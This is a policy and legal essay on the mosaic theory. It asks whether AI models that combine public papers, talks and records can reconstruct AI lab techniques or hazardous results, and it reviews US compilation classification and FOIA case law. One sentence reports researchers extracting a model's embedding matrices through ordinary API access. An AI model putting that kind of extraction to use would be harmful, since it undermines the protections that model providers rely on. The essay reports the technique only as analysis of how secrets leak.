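# Can AI research secrets survive models that piece together public information?

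## How a secret can be lost without a leak

According to the mosaic theory, pieces of information that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. Intelligence agencies collect information on this principle, and governments use it to justify withholding documents that seem harmless individually. The same reasoning applies to AI companies and scientific laboratories, because a capable AI model can now read everything published on subjects related to a secret and suggest what the secret is.

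Suppose a lab has found a training method that halves the cost of building a model, and has told nobody. Two of its researchers gave a talk on a related problem last year, a university group has published part of the mathematics, and the lab is advertising for the kind of engineer the method needs. Anyone can give this public material to a model and ask what the lab is probably doing. The lab has to decide whether the method is still worth guarding, and whether to hold back its next paper, even if that paper seems innocent. A government agency with a result about a dangerous pathogen faces the same decision, with worse consequences if it is wrong, and so does an official or judge who must weigh someone else's claim that a result needs guarding.

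A car's movements are an everyday example of the mosaic theory. One trip to a pharmacy tells an onlooker almost nothing about the driver, but a month of trips reveals the driver's job, health and friends. US judges considered this problem in a case where the government tracked a defendant's car by GPS for nearly a month, which Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. The legal scholar David Pozen similarly concluded in a 2005 article that the theory is "essentially valid" but that agencies have applied it in ways nobody could falsify (the abstract appears in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*). The theory doesn't show that a particular collection of harmless facts gives away a secret,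 only that some collections do.

A compilation is existing information gathered from several sources. For example, a neighbour might copy every house sale on the street from the public register into one spreadsheet. The mosaic theory concerns the few compilations that reveal more than their individual items do.

Two kinds of secret matter here. The first is an algorithmic insight, which is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. A familiar example is having a model work through a problem step by step before it answers. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). Their definition covers improvements to training, to the refinement of a model after its main training, and to the way a finished model runs, but excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained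 model), raw data, and general knowledge that is already public. These insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code.

A hazardous insight is scientific or technical knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm. On a small scale, the warning on a bottle of bleach never to mix it with other cleaners protects nearly everyone who reads it but could help the rare reader who means harm. Knowledge of what makes a pathogen spread more easily between people could also protect or harm, with far more lives at stake.

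### Theft, product study and reconstruction

The most familiar ways to lose a secret are theft and leaks. An intruder copies the files, or an employee sells them or talks too freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 such routes, and the experts they consulted worried most about the human ones, partly because some secrets are short enough to reveal in conversation. Participants in their workshop pointed out that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could reveal the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

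A holder can also lose a secret by releasing a product that contains it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term observability for how easily outsiders can detect a secret this way, and it varies a great deal. Outsiders can partly infer a new model's architecture from its outputs and response times, and the idea of a reasoning model was obvious to anyone who used one. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. In at least one case, researchers went beyond inference and used ordinary access to OpenAI's programming interface to extract embedding matrices, the tables of numbers that a model uses to represent words.

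Reconstruction means working out a secret, without theft or a leak, from lawfully available material such as papers, patents, talks, job advertisements or official statistics. It overlaps with product study, since published benchmark scores can also reveal something about a model's design. The subject here is reconstruction, the route that the mosaic theory describes. None of the 44 routes in the RAND study consists of reading published material. Vetting staff and locking down servers do not prevent reconstruction. The holder can limit only what it publishes itself, and much of the relevant material will come from other people.

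### What the law protects

A government keeps secrets by legal authority. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials to classify information in the first place. They may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Under certain conditions, the order also permits classification by compilation, which means classifying a collection of unclassified items because together they reveal something none of them reveals alone.

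A company can protect a secret by restricting access to its files and offices, binding its staff and partners by contract, and suing under trade secret law. A contract binds only the people who signed it, while trade secret law can also apply to people who signed nothing. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers almost any technical or business information, including compilations. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it "through proper means".

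Under this statute, whether a rival has misappropriated a secret depends mostly on whether they acquired it by improper means. Theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper, but reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition are not. A rival who takes a product apart or works out the method from published papers has therefore not misappropriated anything, although a customer's contract may separately forbid taking the product apart.

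The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction, lists actual secrecy first among the things an owner must show. A result that any competent reader could piece together in an afternoon with an AI model might fail that requirement, and the owner could then lose protection even against someone who stole it.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

The work of Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, is the best evidence that a secret can last long after its pieces are in print. In the 1980s he looked for valuable facts that the scientific literature implied but nobody had noticed.

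The first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for making such discoveries, describes the chain of findings. A few articles reported that Raynaud patients had unusually viscous blood, with red cells that changed shape less easily than normal. Other articles, whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. One literature therefore connected fish oil (A) to these properties of the blood (B), and the other connected B to Raynaud's (C). The connection from A to C was the hypothesis that fish oil might help Raynaud patients. Swanson (1989) later wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that nobody had proposed it.

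Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested the idea in a double-blind trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold and delay the spasm of the blood vessels. The trial was small, and one success is little evidence of how often the method works. But it does show that two sets of published articles can together contain a useful answer that appears in neither.

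Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, quotes him describing the scientific literature as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections". This is the mosaic theory presented as a benefit. The other cases Bekhuis lists include magnesium and migraine and, more worryingly, viruses as weapons.

The migraine case is odder because the answer itself was already in print. In 1973 a physician named Vosgerau reported that injections of a magnesium compound had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other authors cited the article twice in the next fifteen years, according to *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011). In 1988 Swanson published an analysis of eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Over the following decade about 57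 articles cited Vosgerau or one of two other neglected reports, and all but two of these articles also cited Swanson. The number of possible questions helps explain the neglect. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the index of the medical literature, which makes over 300 million pairs that someone might look up.

The two cases differ in how much withholding an item could help. According to *EpiphaNet*, the fish oil chain ran through a few reports about the blood of Raynaud patients, and that chain would have been broken without them. Such an item is a key piece, meaning that nobody can infer the secret from the other available items. Magnesium and migraine had eleven connections, so suppressing any one of them would have left ten. An item's marginal disclosure is how much its release raises the chance that a reader infers the secret. It can be large in the first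 situation and close to nothing in the second. An official who says only that the pieces "add up" has not said which situation applies.

Swanson's method also produced hypotheses rather than established findings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that automated versions have the same limit, because a large network of published claims contains an enormous number of paths between concepts, most of them scientifically meaningless, and only experiments can establish which connections are real. Someone reconstructing a secret therefore has to test a list of candidates, whereas the secret's holder already knows what works.

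### What it means for a secret to survive

No holder should expect a secret of this kind to last forever. It survives if a rival gets it later, or spends more to get it, than if the holder had published it. Even the US classification system works on roughly this basis. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to set a date or event for declassification and prohibits keeping any information classified indefinitely.

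Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term shelf life for how long a secret stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it. They think some AI techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They cite a figure that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, if a secret technique halves a lab's computing needs, a rival without it would need about eight months of ordinary progress to match the lab's present efficiency. If the technique cuts those needs tenfold, the rival would need a little over two years. The eight-month figure is an average from before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so these times could well be shorter now. If the rival reconstructs the technique, the lead shrinks to however long the reconstruction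 and testing take.

Cost can matter as much as time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. The same is true of a reconstructed recipe. If an insight is hazardous, delay gives others time to prepare defences, and added cost may stop a small group while hardly slowing a state.

By late 2026, AI models have increased the amount of material that someone can search for connections and made the search cheaper. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, reported that its model had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA datasets with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. In spring 2026, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues tested in *GIANTS* (2026) whether models could infer the central idea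 of a new paper from two earlier ones. This was still hard for general-purpose models, but a small model trained for the task did much better.

Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the enzyme finding is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but he did not allege deliberate copying. If the finding did not draw on the shared work, AI agents reached an unpublished result from DNA data, and the Copenhagen team lost its lead without any leak.

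## When the US government may classify a collection of unclassified facts

The government's power to classify by compilation comes from a single provision of an executive order, a directive that a president can issue without Congress. Executive orders govern almost the whole classification system, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute.

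### The test in section 1.7(e)

Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in December 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must itself meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, gives the example of a satellite photograph of a field. The photograph alone may need no protection, but adding the date, time, location and the satellite's orbit can produce something highly classified. The additional relationship might be between the satellite's position and the detail its camera captured from there, which would help a foreign military work out what the satellite can photograph.

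A compilation that only saves the reader time does not qualify for classification. Sorting 200 published contracts by date makes them easier to use, but it reveals a relationship only if the dates show a pattern, such as spending on one component doubling after a failed test. The order does not define "association" or "relationship", so officials have wide discretion to decide that a compilation reveals one.

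The relationship must then meet the same conditions as any classified fact. An authorised official must classify it and be able to identify the damage that disclosure could cause, the government must own or control the information, and the information must concern one of eight listed subjects. An AI technique would most likely come under scientific and technological matters relating to national security, or under the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. A result about a dangerous pathogen could come under weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

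The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government. Its *Classified National Security Information* (2010) lets officials meet the damage condition without writing down the expected damage when they make the decision. They must be able to do so later if someone challenges the decision or demands access. The first written account of what a compilation reveals may therefore come only after someone requests the compilation. The order also forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, but nobody can enforce that rule in court.

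The last part of the test is that the individual items do not already reveal the relationship. If one budget line names the secret site, that line alone reveals the secret, and classifying the whole budget as a compilation would be a mistake. The test compares the compilation only with its own items, and Section 1.7(e) does not expressly require an official to consider whether an outsider could collect them. That possibility can still be relevant to the damage condition, since releasing a list that a foreign intelligence service could already make does little further harm.

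Under the implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, each unclassified paragraph keeps its "(U)" mark even when the compilation is classified, so a page can have "SECRET" at the top and "(U)" beside every paragraph. The document must come with clear instructions explaining when its parts form a classified compilation and when they do not. These instructions are a good place to start when judging someone else's claim that a compilation is classified, because an official who cannot write them has probably not worked out what relationship the compilation reveals.

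The *Methodology for Determining Appropriateness of an Original Classification Decision*, a checklist for reviewers from the time of the previous order, covers the same points in three questions. They are whether the compilation reveals an additional relationship that meets the standards, whether an official with the proper authority decided that it does, and whether the individual items leave that relationship unrevealed. The checklist ends by claiming that a simple document review, with follow-up questions if necessary, can answer all three. A document review can establish who signed the decision, but a reviewer can't tell from the markings whether the items already reveal the relationship, because that depends on what a knowledgeable reader could infer from the items.

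### Whether the order still applies

The order was still in force in December 2026, and no president had amended its compilation test. In March, an ISOO (2026) notice on AI confirmed that the order and its implementing rules govern how agencies handle classified information. *Classified National Security Information* (2010) still cited the order as its legal authority in the mid-2026 Code of Federal Regulations. The test's wording predates the order. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, quoted the same test from the previous order, which dates from 2003.

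A president could replace Executive Order 13526 without a vote in Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), a manual on writing classification guides, allows for a replacement by referring to Executive Order 13526 "or successor order". Classification guides list which facts about a programme staff must classify and at what level.

### Quist's case against classifying bare compilations

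Arvin Quist, who wrote on classification for the Department of Energy, made the most thorough argument against classifying compilations in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1992), before the present test existed. The order then in force, from 1982, had no clause on compilations. It did allow officials to consider damage from information "in the context of other information", and some of them took this as permission to classify compilations.

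Quist worried that if the government doesn't protect the individual items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's copy then costs money without keeping anything from the adversary, and staff learn not to take classification markings seriously.

Quist's main argument rests on a rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, from the Energy Department's classification guides. Under this rule, nobody may divide a classified fact into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compared the fact to a classified photograph cut into a jigsaw puzzle. If the whole picture is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, or anyone could put the puzzle together. So if every piece was correctly left unclassified, assembling them cannot reveal a secret. If it does, somebody misclassified at least one piece. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the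 US nuclear programme, had given its staff essentially the same instruction in 1958.

He also argued that a compilation of unclassified items does no damage to national security. Information is classified only if its release could cause such damage, so each unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero.

This second argument is wrong because two facts can do more damage together than the sum of the damage each does alone. Suppose the code to a safe is the last three digits of the sum of two numbers, each on its own slip of paper, and the first number was chosen at random. Someone who finds one slip learns nothing about the code, because all 1,000 codes remain equally likely, but someone who finds both can open the safe. Quist recognised the opposite problem elsewhere in the same chapter. He proposed that a hundred different Confidential items might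 deserve the higher level of Secret, but he excluded a hundred passwords to the same computer, since losing them all is hardly worse than losing one.

The example does not refute the keystone principle, under which the owner of the safe should lock up one of the slips. But the principle is an instruction to officials, and it works only if they can and do follow it. When a compilation is revealing, Quist recommends going back and classifying one or more of the pieces. Under the present order, once the government has properly declassified and released information, officials may reclassify it only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. That is close to impossible for a document that has been on the internet for a year. If a university or a company published the piece, the government may never have had the power to classify it.

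Classifying each piece can also hide more information than classifying only the compilation. Defence officials have sometimes classified lists of the unclassified titles of secret research projects, because the full list showed where military research was heading. Quist proposed classifying the titles themselves. That would hide the trend, but it would also keep many individually harmless titles from people with an ordinary use for them.

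### Clerks and experts

Quist objected to classifying some collections of unclassified facts, but not all. He distinguished bare compilations from expert ones, to which the compiler adds something of substance. A clerk could make a bare compilation without understanding the subject. His examples include a township map drawn from public land records, a table of road distances between cities and an alphabetical directory of residents. An expert compilation depends on the compiler's judgement. The editors of a chemistry handbook pick out the reliable measurements from among a larger number of doubtful ones, and the writer of a scientific review says which results to believe.

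He applied the ordinary rules to expert compilations. Officials should classify such a compilation if the expert's addition is secret, or if the addition and the existing material become secret once connected. For example, a list of twelve published alloys is a bare compilation. If a weapons engineer marks the one that works, the mark is new information and may be the only part worth protecting.

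Quist also distinguished compilations from what he called associations. A common material may need no protection by itself, for example, but its connection with a secret weapon is secret. He readily accepted classifying such connections. The present test combines the two ideas by allowing officials to classify a compilation, but only for the additional association or relationship it reveals. It is therefore closer to Quist's view than it first appears. The one large difference concerns relationships that any competent reader could work out from the unclassified items alone. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a collection because it reveals such a relationship, whereas Quist would have them correct the classification of the items.

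### The Defense Department's added factor

By contrast, a 1982 Defense Department regulation quoted by Quist said that officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, but might have to in unusual circumstances if the combination "provides an added factor". The regulation did not settle what counts as an added factor.

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian nuclear regulator, gave two examples of what a compilation can add that can justify classifying it: that the information is complete for its intended purpose, and that the compilation represents an official evaluation. An outsider might collect forty of a system's known faults from public reports without knowing whether there are forty or four hundred. An official list headed "all known faults" would show how many there are, even if each fault on it was already public. Classifying the list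 therefore protects information that the outsider could not have got from the public reports.

Quist replied that the individual facts often already contain the supposed added factor. His example was *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a 1982 case in which the Army argued that the readiness ratings of its units together showed its combat potential. In his view, the ratings already contained that conclusion, and anyone who had them could draw it. A Defense Department committee had been similarly sceptical in 1956. Quist also suggested that the department needed compilation so often because its staff classified documents paragraph by paragraph, which made it easy to overlook what two paragraphs revealed together. Classifying the compilation then corrected the mistake. The Energy Department did not mark its nuclear documents paragraph by paragraph, partly because a paragraph's sensitivity depends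 on the paragraphs around it.

So the added-factor view is right where the official compilation contains something a private one would lack, such as a guarantee of completeness or the government's own judgement, but it is weak where the added factor is only a conclusion drawn from public items.

Quist's argument assumes that an adversary can get whatever is unclassified, but a great deal of unclassified information has never left the agency that holds it. Neither side dealt with this case well. Maintenance logs, delivery schedules and staff lists may not need classification individually, yet nobody outside the agency has the full set. Classifying the compilation can then protect a relationship that outsiders have no practical way to find. The Navy seems to have had something like this in mind in 2008, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it told its classifiers to consider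 classification by compilation because of the volume of data on its unclassified and classified networks and websites. The Federation called classification by compilation disputed and open to misuse, since it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

This kind of protection lasts only while the pieces stay within the government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies, and a person can request unclassified records a few at a time. CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* that the Pentagon asked Congress in 2026 to close this route for some of its records. The draft, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, covers "controlled unclassified information", which agencies must handle carefully although it is not classified. The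 defence secretary could withhold such information if it would reveal exploitable vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes and the public interest in releasing it did not outweigh the harm. The proposal follows Quist's logic by protecting the pieces, but it would not require anyone to show that they meet the standard for classification.

### Five hundred missile silos

Quist mentions a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Any rule about compilations must determine whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, is classified.

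The answer depends on what the government is trying to hide, which the example doesn't specify. If the secret is where each silo is, the full list fails the test in section 1.7(e), because it reveals 500 separate locations and no relationship between them. The government should have classified the individual locations instead. If the secret is the layout, even 23 locations may reveal too much. If the silos stand on a regular grid, a few neighbouring locations would give the spacing, and a reader could work out most of the rest.

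The secret might instead be how many silos exist. A list of 499 is within one of the total, but a reader cannot know that unless someone confirms that the list is complete or nearly so. The confirmation is then the sensitive item, as in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance.

The most natural reason to guard the list is that an attacker who wanted to destroy the whole force would need nearly all 500 locations. An attacker with 23 of them would miss 477 silos, while one with 499 would miss a single silo. The damage grows with the length of the list, and no single entry makes a harmless list dangerous. Any cut-off will therefore be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but that is no reason to have none. However, a cut-off does not stop people from combining lists. If an agency will release any 100 locations on request, five people can each ask for a different 100 with no overlap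 and together have all 500.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a better solution in 1959 for production and shipping records that were trivial individually but revealed important totals together. It told its staff to classify enough of the records that nobody could collect a revealing number of them. Suppose 300 of 500 silo locations are enough to do serious damage. The government could leave at most 299 unclassified, so it would have to classify the other 201. Every office would also have to withhold the same 201 every time, because two offices that withheld different sets could together reveal all 500.

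Real guidance has often been vaguer than this. Quist describes guides on communications security under which an inventory report of certain equipment was unclassified, but a "substantially complete" listing for a facility was classified. He asks whether that meant 75 per cent, or 85, 95 or 99. Staff who apply a guide have no authority to make original classification decisions, but they would be making one if they picked a number. A guide that offered only that phrase would also be hard to reconcile with the current requirement for clear instructions.

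### Compilations that take a lot of work

Quist considered one exception to his rule, a bare compilation that took a great deal of work to put together. Governments sometimes classify technical data that an adversary could produce independently, simply to make the adversary spend the effort, and they could classify such a compilation for the same reason. His yardstick was 15 person-years of effort, a guideline that officials had used when considering declassification during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

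He rejected the exception, arguing that the effort principle covers data that take scientific or technical expertise to produce, while a bare compilation takes only labour. He found support in commercial law, where most US courts did not grant copyright for the labour of gathering facts, and the effort of arranging public information did not make the arrangement a trade secret.

These comparisons are not very persuasive, because copyright rewards originality, while classification is supposed to delay an adversary. The work takes the adversary 15 person-years whether clerks or physicists do it. Given the law and technology of 1992, the exception was more reasonable than Quist acknowledged.

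It is much less reasonable now. Fifteen person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year, come to 30,000 hours. A thousand copies of an AI model, each working as fast as a clerk, would finish in 30 hours. So Quist's conclusion looks right today for a reason he did not give, at least where the pieces are public and a machine can read them. The labour still matters where the pieces exist only on paper or must be requested in person. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that the Defense Department has a backlog of roughly 140 million hard-copy pages.

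### When a model supplies the expertise

Quist also had a rule that an official classifying a single item must assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all the related unclassified information. This rule makes the keystone principle workable because it requires officials to judge each piece by what it would add to all the others.

In 1992 few people had read everything released on a subject, so an official who overlooked a connection could hope that foreign analysts would overlook it too. A model that can search the whole public record comes much closer to the expert reader Quist described. It also has some knowledge of most fields of technology, while Quist's expert knew only one. Officials therefore now have to take the rule literally, though its wording has not changed.

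Checking every combination by hand is impractical, because a thousand unclassified reports make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, any of which might reveal something. An agency could have a model search them, but ISOO's 2026 notice prohibits staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that connect to the internet or to other environments not approved for that information. An official therefore cannot describe a secret to an ordinary chatbot and ask whether public reports reveal it.

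Models also make it hard to apply Quist's distinction between clerical and expert compiling. Someone can ask a model to list every published report on a subject, which is clerk's work, and then ask which ones matter and what they imply together, which used to take a specialist. Quist could treat expert compilations differently because the expert contributed something that was not in the pieces. If an adversary's model can make the same contribution, the government protects little by classifying its own version. An official expert can still add knowledge from inside the programme. If a model lists five plausible ways a system could work, a government engineer who marks the right one saves the adversary from testing the other four.

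The test in section 1.7(e) depends on what a compilation "reveals", but the order does not specify to whom. A more capable reader can find additional relationships in more collections, so officials can argue that more collections qualify for classification. But if the pieces are public, the same reader can find the relationship without the government's help, so classifying the collection achieves less. An official who cites the power of AI models as the reason for classifying a compilation therefore also needs to explain what an adversary with such a model would still lack, whether that is an unreleased piece, an assurance that the list is complete or an official judgement.

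Inside the government, an AI assistant that answers questions by retrieving passages from thousands of files creates a new, unreviewed compilation with every answer. The Code of Federal Regulations has a rule for database results whose classification varies with the query. If no mechanism exists to determine the right marking, the result should by default carry the highest classification level of anything in the database, along with a warning. This default is cautious when some entries are classified, but when every entry is unclassified, it marks the answer unclassified even if the answer reveals a relationship that an official would have classified. ISOO's notice on AI does not mention compilation.

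In October 2026, according to Lawrence and Vincent, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to run a small trial, within six months, of AI classification tools that the Air Force had developed. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. The executive order reserves those decisions for authorised officials, so a tool may flag a compilation, but an official must decide whether to classify it. Lawrence and Vincent also warn that faster declassification could give adversaries more fragments from which to infer sensitive information. The tools could reduce that danger if they compared each planned release with everything already public, because a document that is harmless alone may reveal something sensitive when combined with an earlier one.

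## How courts judge the claim that harmless pieces add up to a secret

Usually, nobody outside the government checks an official's claim that a collection reveals a secret until someone requests the documents, normally under FOIA. If the agency refuses and the requester sues, the agency files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an official describes the records in general terms and explains what harm releasing them would cause. The judge normally rules on the written filings, without a trial, so the affidavit may be the only evidence of what the pieces would reveal.

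FOIA has nine exemptions, and agencies have made mosaic claims under several of them. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, including compilations that meet the executive order's test. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records whose release could cause one of several listed harms, such as interfering with enforcement proceedings. Formally, the rules favour the requester. Courts must read the exemptions narrowly, and the government must prove that one applies. Sentelle (2003) acknowledged both rules in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* before ruling for the government. An agency must also release any harmless part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest.

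National security cases work differently in practice, as the rulings collected in the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1 show. An agency's explanation has to be "logical and plausible", and in 2007 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that little proof is necessary beyond a plausible assertion that the information is properly classified. Judges accept that any prediction of harm is partly speculative. In these cases, the D.C. Circuit treats having a judge read the disputed documents in private as a last resort. One trial judge held in 1998 that the result of combining the pieces need not be self-evident. Another accepted an official's word in 2018 despite the argument that similar information was already on the internet.

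### How the theory entered the case law

The mosaic theory came into these cases as a reason for judges not to examine secrecy claims too closely. Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information without written permission, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972). He later wrote about the agency, and the government went to court to stop him. The court upheld an injunction against his publishing classified information he had acquired in the job because he had signed the agreement, as Judge Haynsworth explained in the sequel, *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*.

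The ruling therefore rested on a contract, and the government did not have to prove that any particular set of facts formed a mosaic. But the court also said that judges should not review whether material deserved its classification. It reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the subject, and that judges cannot learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell the difference. Later courts have often quoted the remark about trivial items.

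Six years later the D.C. Circuit applied the idea to a specific inference. In *Halkin v. Helms* (Robb, 1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. The agency's watchlists had included about 1,200 Americans over time. The government relied on the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence from a lawsuit, rather than on a FOIA exemption. The parties disputed whether the NSA had to admit or deny intercepting each plaintiff's messages.

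The plaintiffs argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods. Robb called this "naive". A foreign organisation knows which plaintiffs it has written to, and over which circuits. Suppose it had cabled one plaintiff through one company and a second through another, and the NSA admitted having only the first plaintiff's messages. The organisation would then have good reason to think the first company's circuit was the unsafe one. Answers about several plaintiffs could make it more confident.

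The court upheld the privilege for both interception programmes, although the trial judge had ordered the NSA to answer about one of them because so much about it was already public. Without an answer, the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages.

*Halkin* is easier to defend than most later rulings because Robb identified the secret, the pieces, what the adversary already knew, and how the pieces would lead to the secret. But the trial judge read three affidavits and heard the NSA's deputy director in private, without the plaintiffs' lawyers, so nobody with an interest in finding flaws in the government's evidence saw all of it. The government also had to show only a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets.

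### Lists of unclassified items

Other cases concern lists whose individual entries the government itself had called unclassified. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, which Quist discusses in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of all 168 of its major combat units in each of four areas. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, pointing out that different people could ask for the units one by one. An Army affidavit had said that officials would notice such an attempt early and refuse the requests.

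The D.C. Circuit reversed in 1982. It accepted statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified, and it deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation. It also accepted that the full set of ratings had an "added factor" of sensitivity. Immediately after refusing the reporter, the Army had rewritten the regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential.

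This makes *Taylor* a weak precedent for the mosaic theory, though the Department of Justice guide cites it in support of the theory. If the Army would have refused 168 separate requests, it did not regard the individual ratings as harmless. Quist likewise thought the result depended mostly on the generals' statements and the rewritten regulation.

The Third Circuit appeals court was more demanding in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). The Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted the department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed military research reports and had been classified as compilations. The court accepted that harmless information can become harmful in context, but it sent the case back for several factual questions to be settled. One was whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public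 libraries. Foreign analysts could read that catalogue too, so the overlap would help show how much the classification was protecting.

The Committee still did not get the bulletins. By the time the case returned to the trial court, the department had replaced them with a publication that left out some of the information. The Committee argued that the department could therefore edit the old bulletins the same way, but the judge rejected the argument without filing a written opinion.

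A trial court had tried a different compromise in 1978, over the titles of policy memoranda from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Many of the titles were unclassified. The Council's staff secretary argued that together the titles would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the government and how it reacted to world events. The court allowed the Council to withhold the dated, chronological list, but left the requester free to ask for any document that gave the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Scrambling hides the timing, but it would not help if the topics alone gave the secret away.

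### Sims and the September 11 detainees

The Supreme Court adopted the mosaic argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names and institutions of researchers who had worked on a CIA behaviour-modification programme. A statute made the CIA's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods", so the agency could rely on Exemption 3. The Court allowed it to withhold institutions as well as names, because a reader could use the institution to identify the researcher. For example, anyone who knew that a small college had taken part could look up who had taught psychology there.

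The CIA had already named many of the institutions, so the requesters argued that it could no longer withhold the others. The Court disagreed, because a government may reveal some information to send a message to an ally or an adversary. The Court deferred mainly because the director knows "the whole picture," which judges do not.

*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* extended this reasoning to unclassified law enforcement records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained over 700 people on immigration charges and 134 on federal criminal charges. It also detained an undisclosed number of material witnesses, people held on a judge's order because they may have relevant evidence. That October, civil liberties groups cited press reports of mistreatment and asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest.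 The Department of Justice named the people facing criminal charges but withheld most of the other information requested.

The trial judge ordered the department to release the names. The judge held that Exemption 7(A), which covers interference with enforcement proceedings, requires assessing the effect of each disclosure individually, and that mosaic arguments belong only under Exemption 1. The D.C. Circuit reversed 2–1 in 2003. Sentelle wrote for the majority that deference depends on the danger to national security, whichever exemption the agency cites. An agency can therefore win on a mosaic argument even if it hasn't classified the information.

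Sentelle describes the inference much as Robb does. A terrorist organisation roughly knows where its members were in September 2001. By comparing this with a complete list of detainees, it could see which members the investigators had found, which they had missed and where they were looking. Even if it suspected a member was in custody, an official list would remove the doubt. The court also allowed the department to withhold the lawyers' names, because journalists could contact the lawyers and rebuild the list of detainees.

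Judge David Tatel dissented. He accepted that the department could probably withhold some of the names, but objected that it had treated every detainee alike, even though one of its own officials had conceded that some were innocent of any involvement and had no useful information. Tatel asked what a terrorist organisation could learn about the investigation from the name of someone it did not know. The majority replied that such people might have known the hijackers or attended the same mosque. Tatel answered that an official should then say so under oath.

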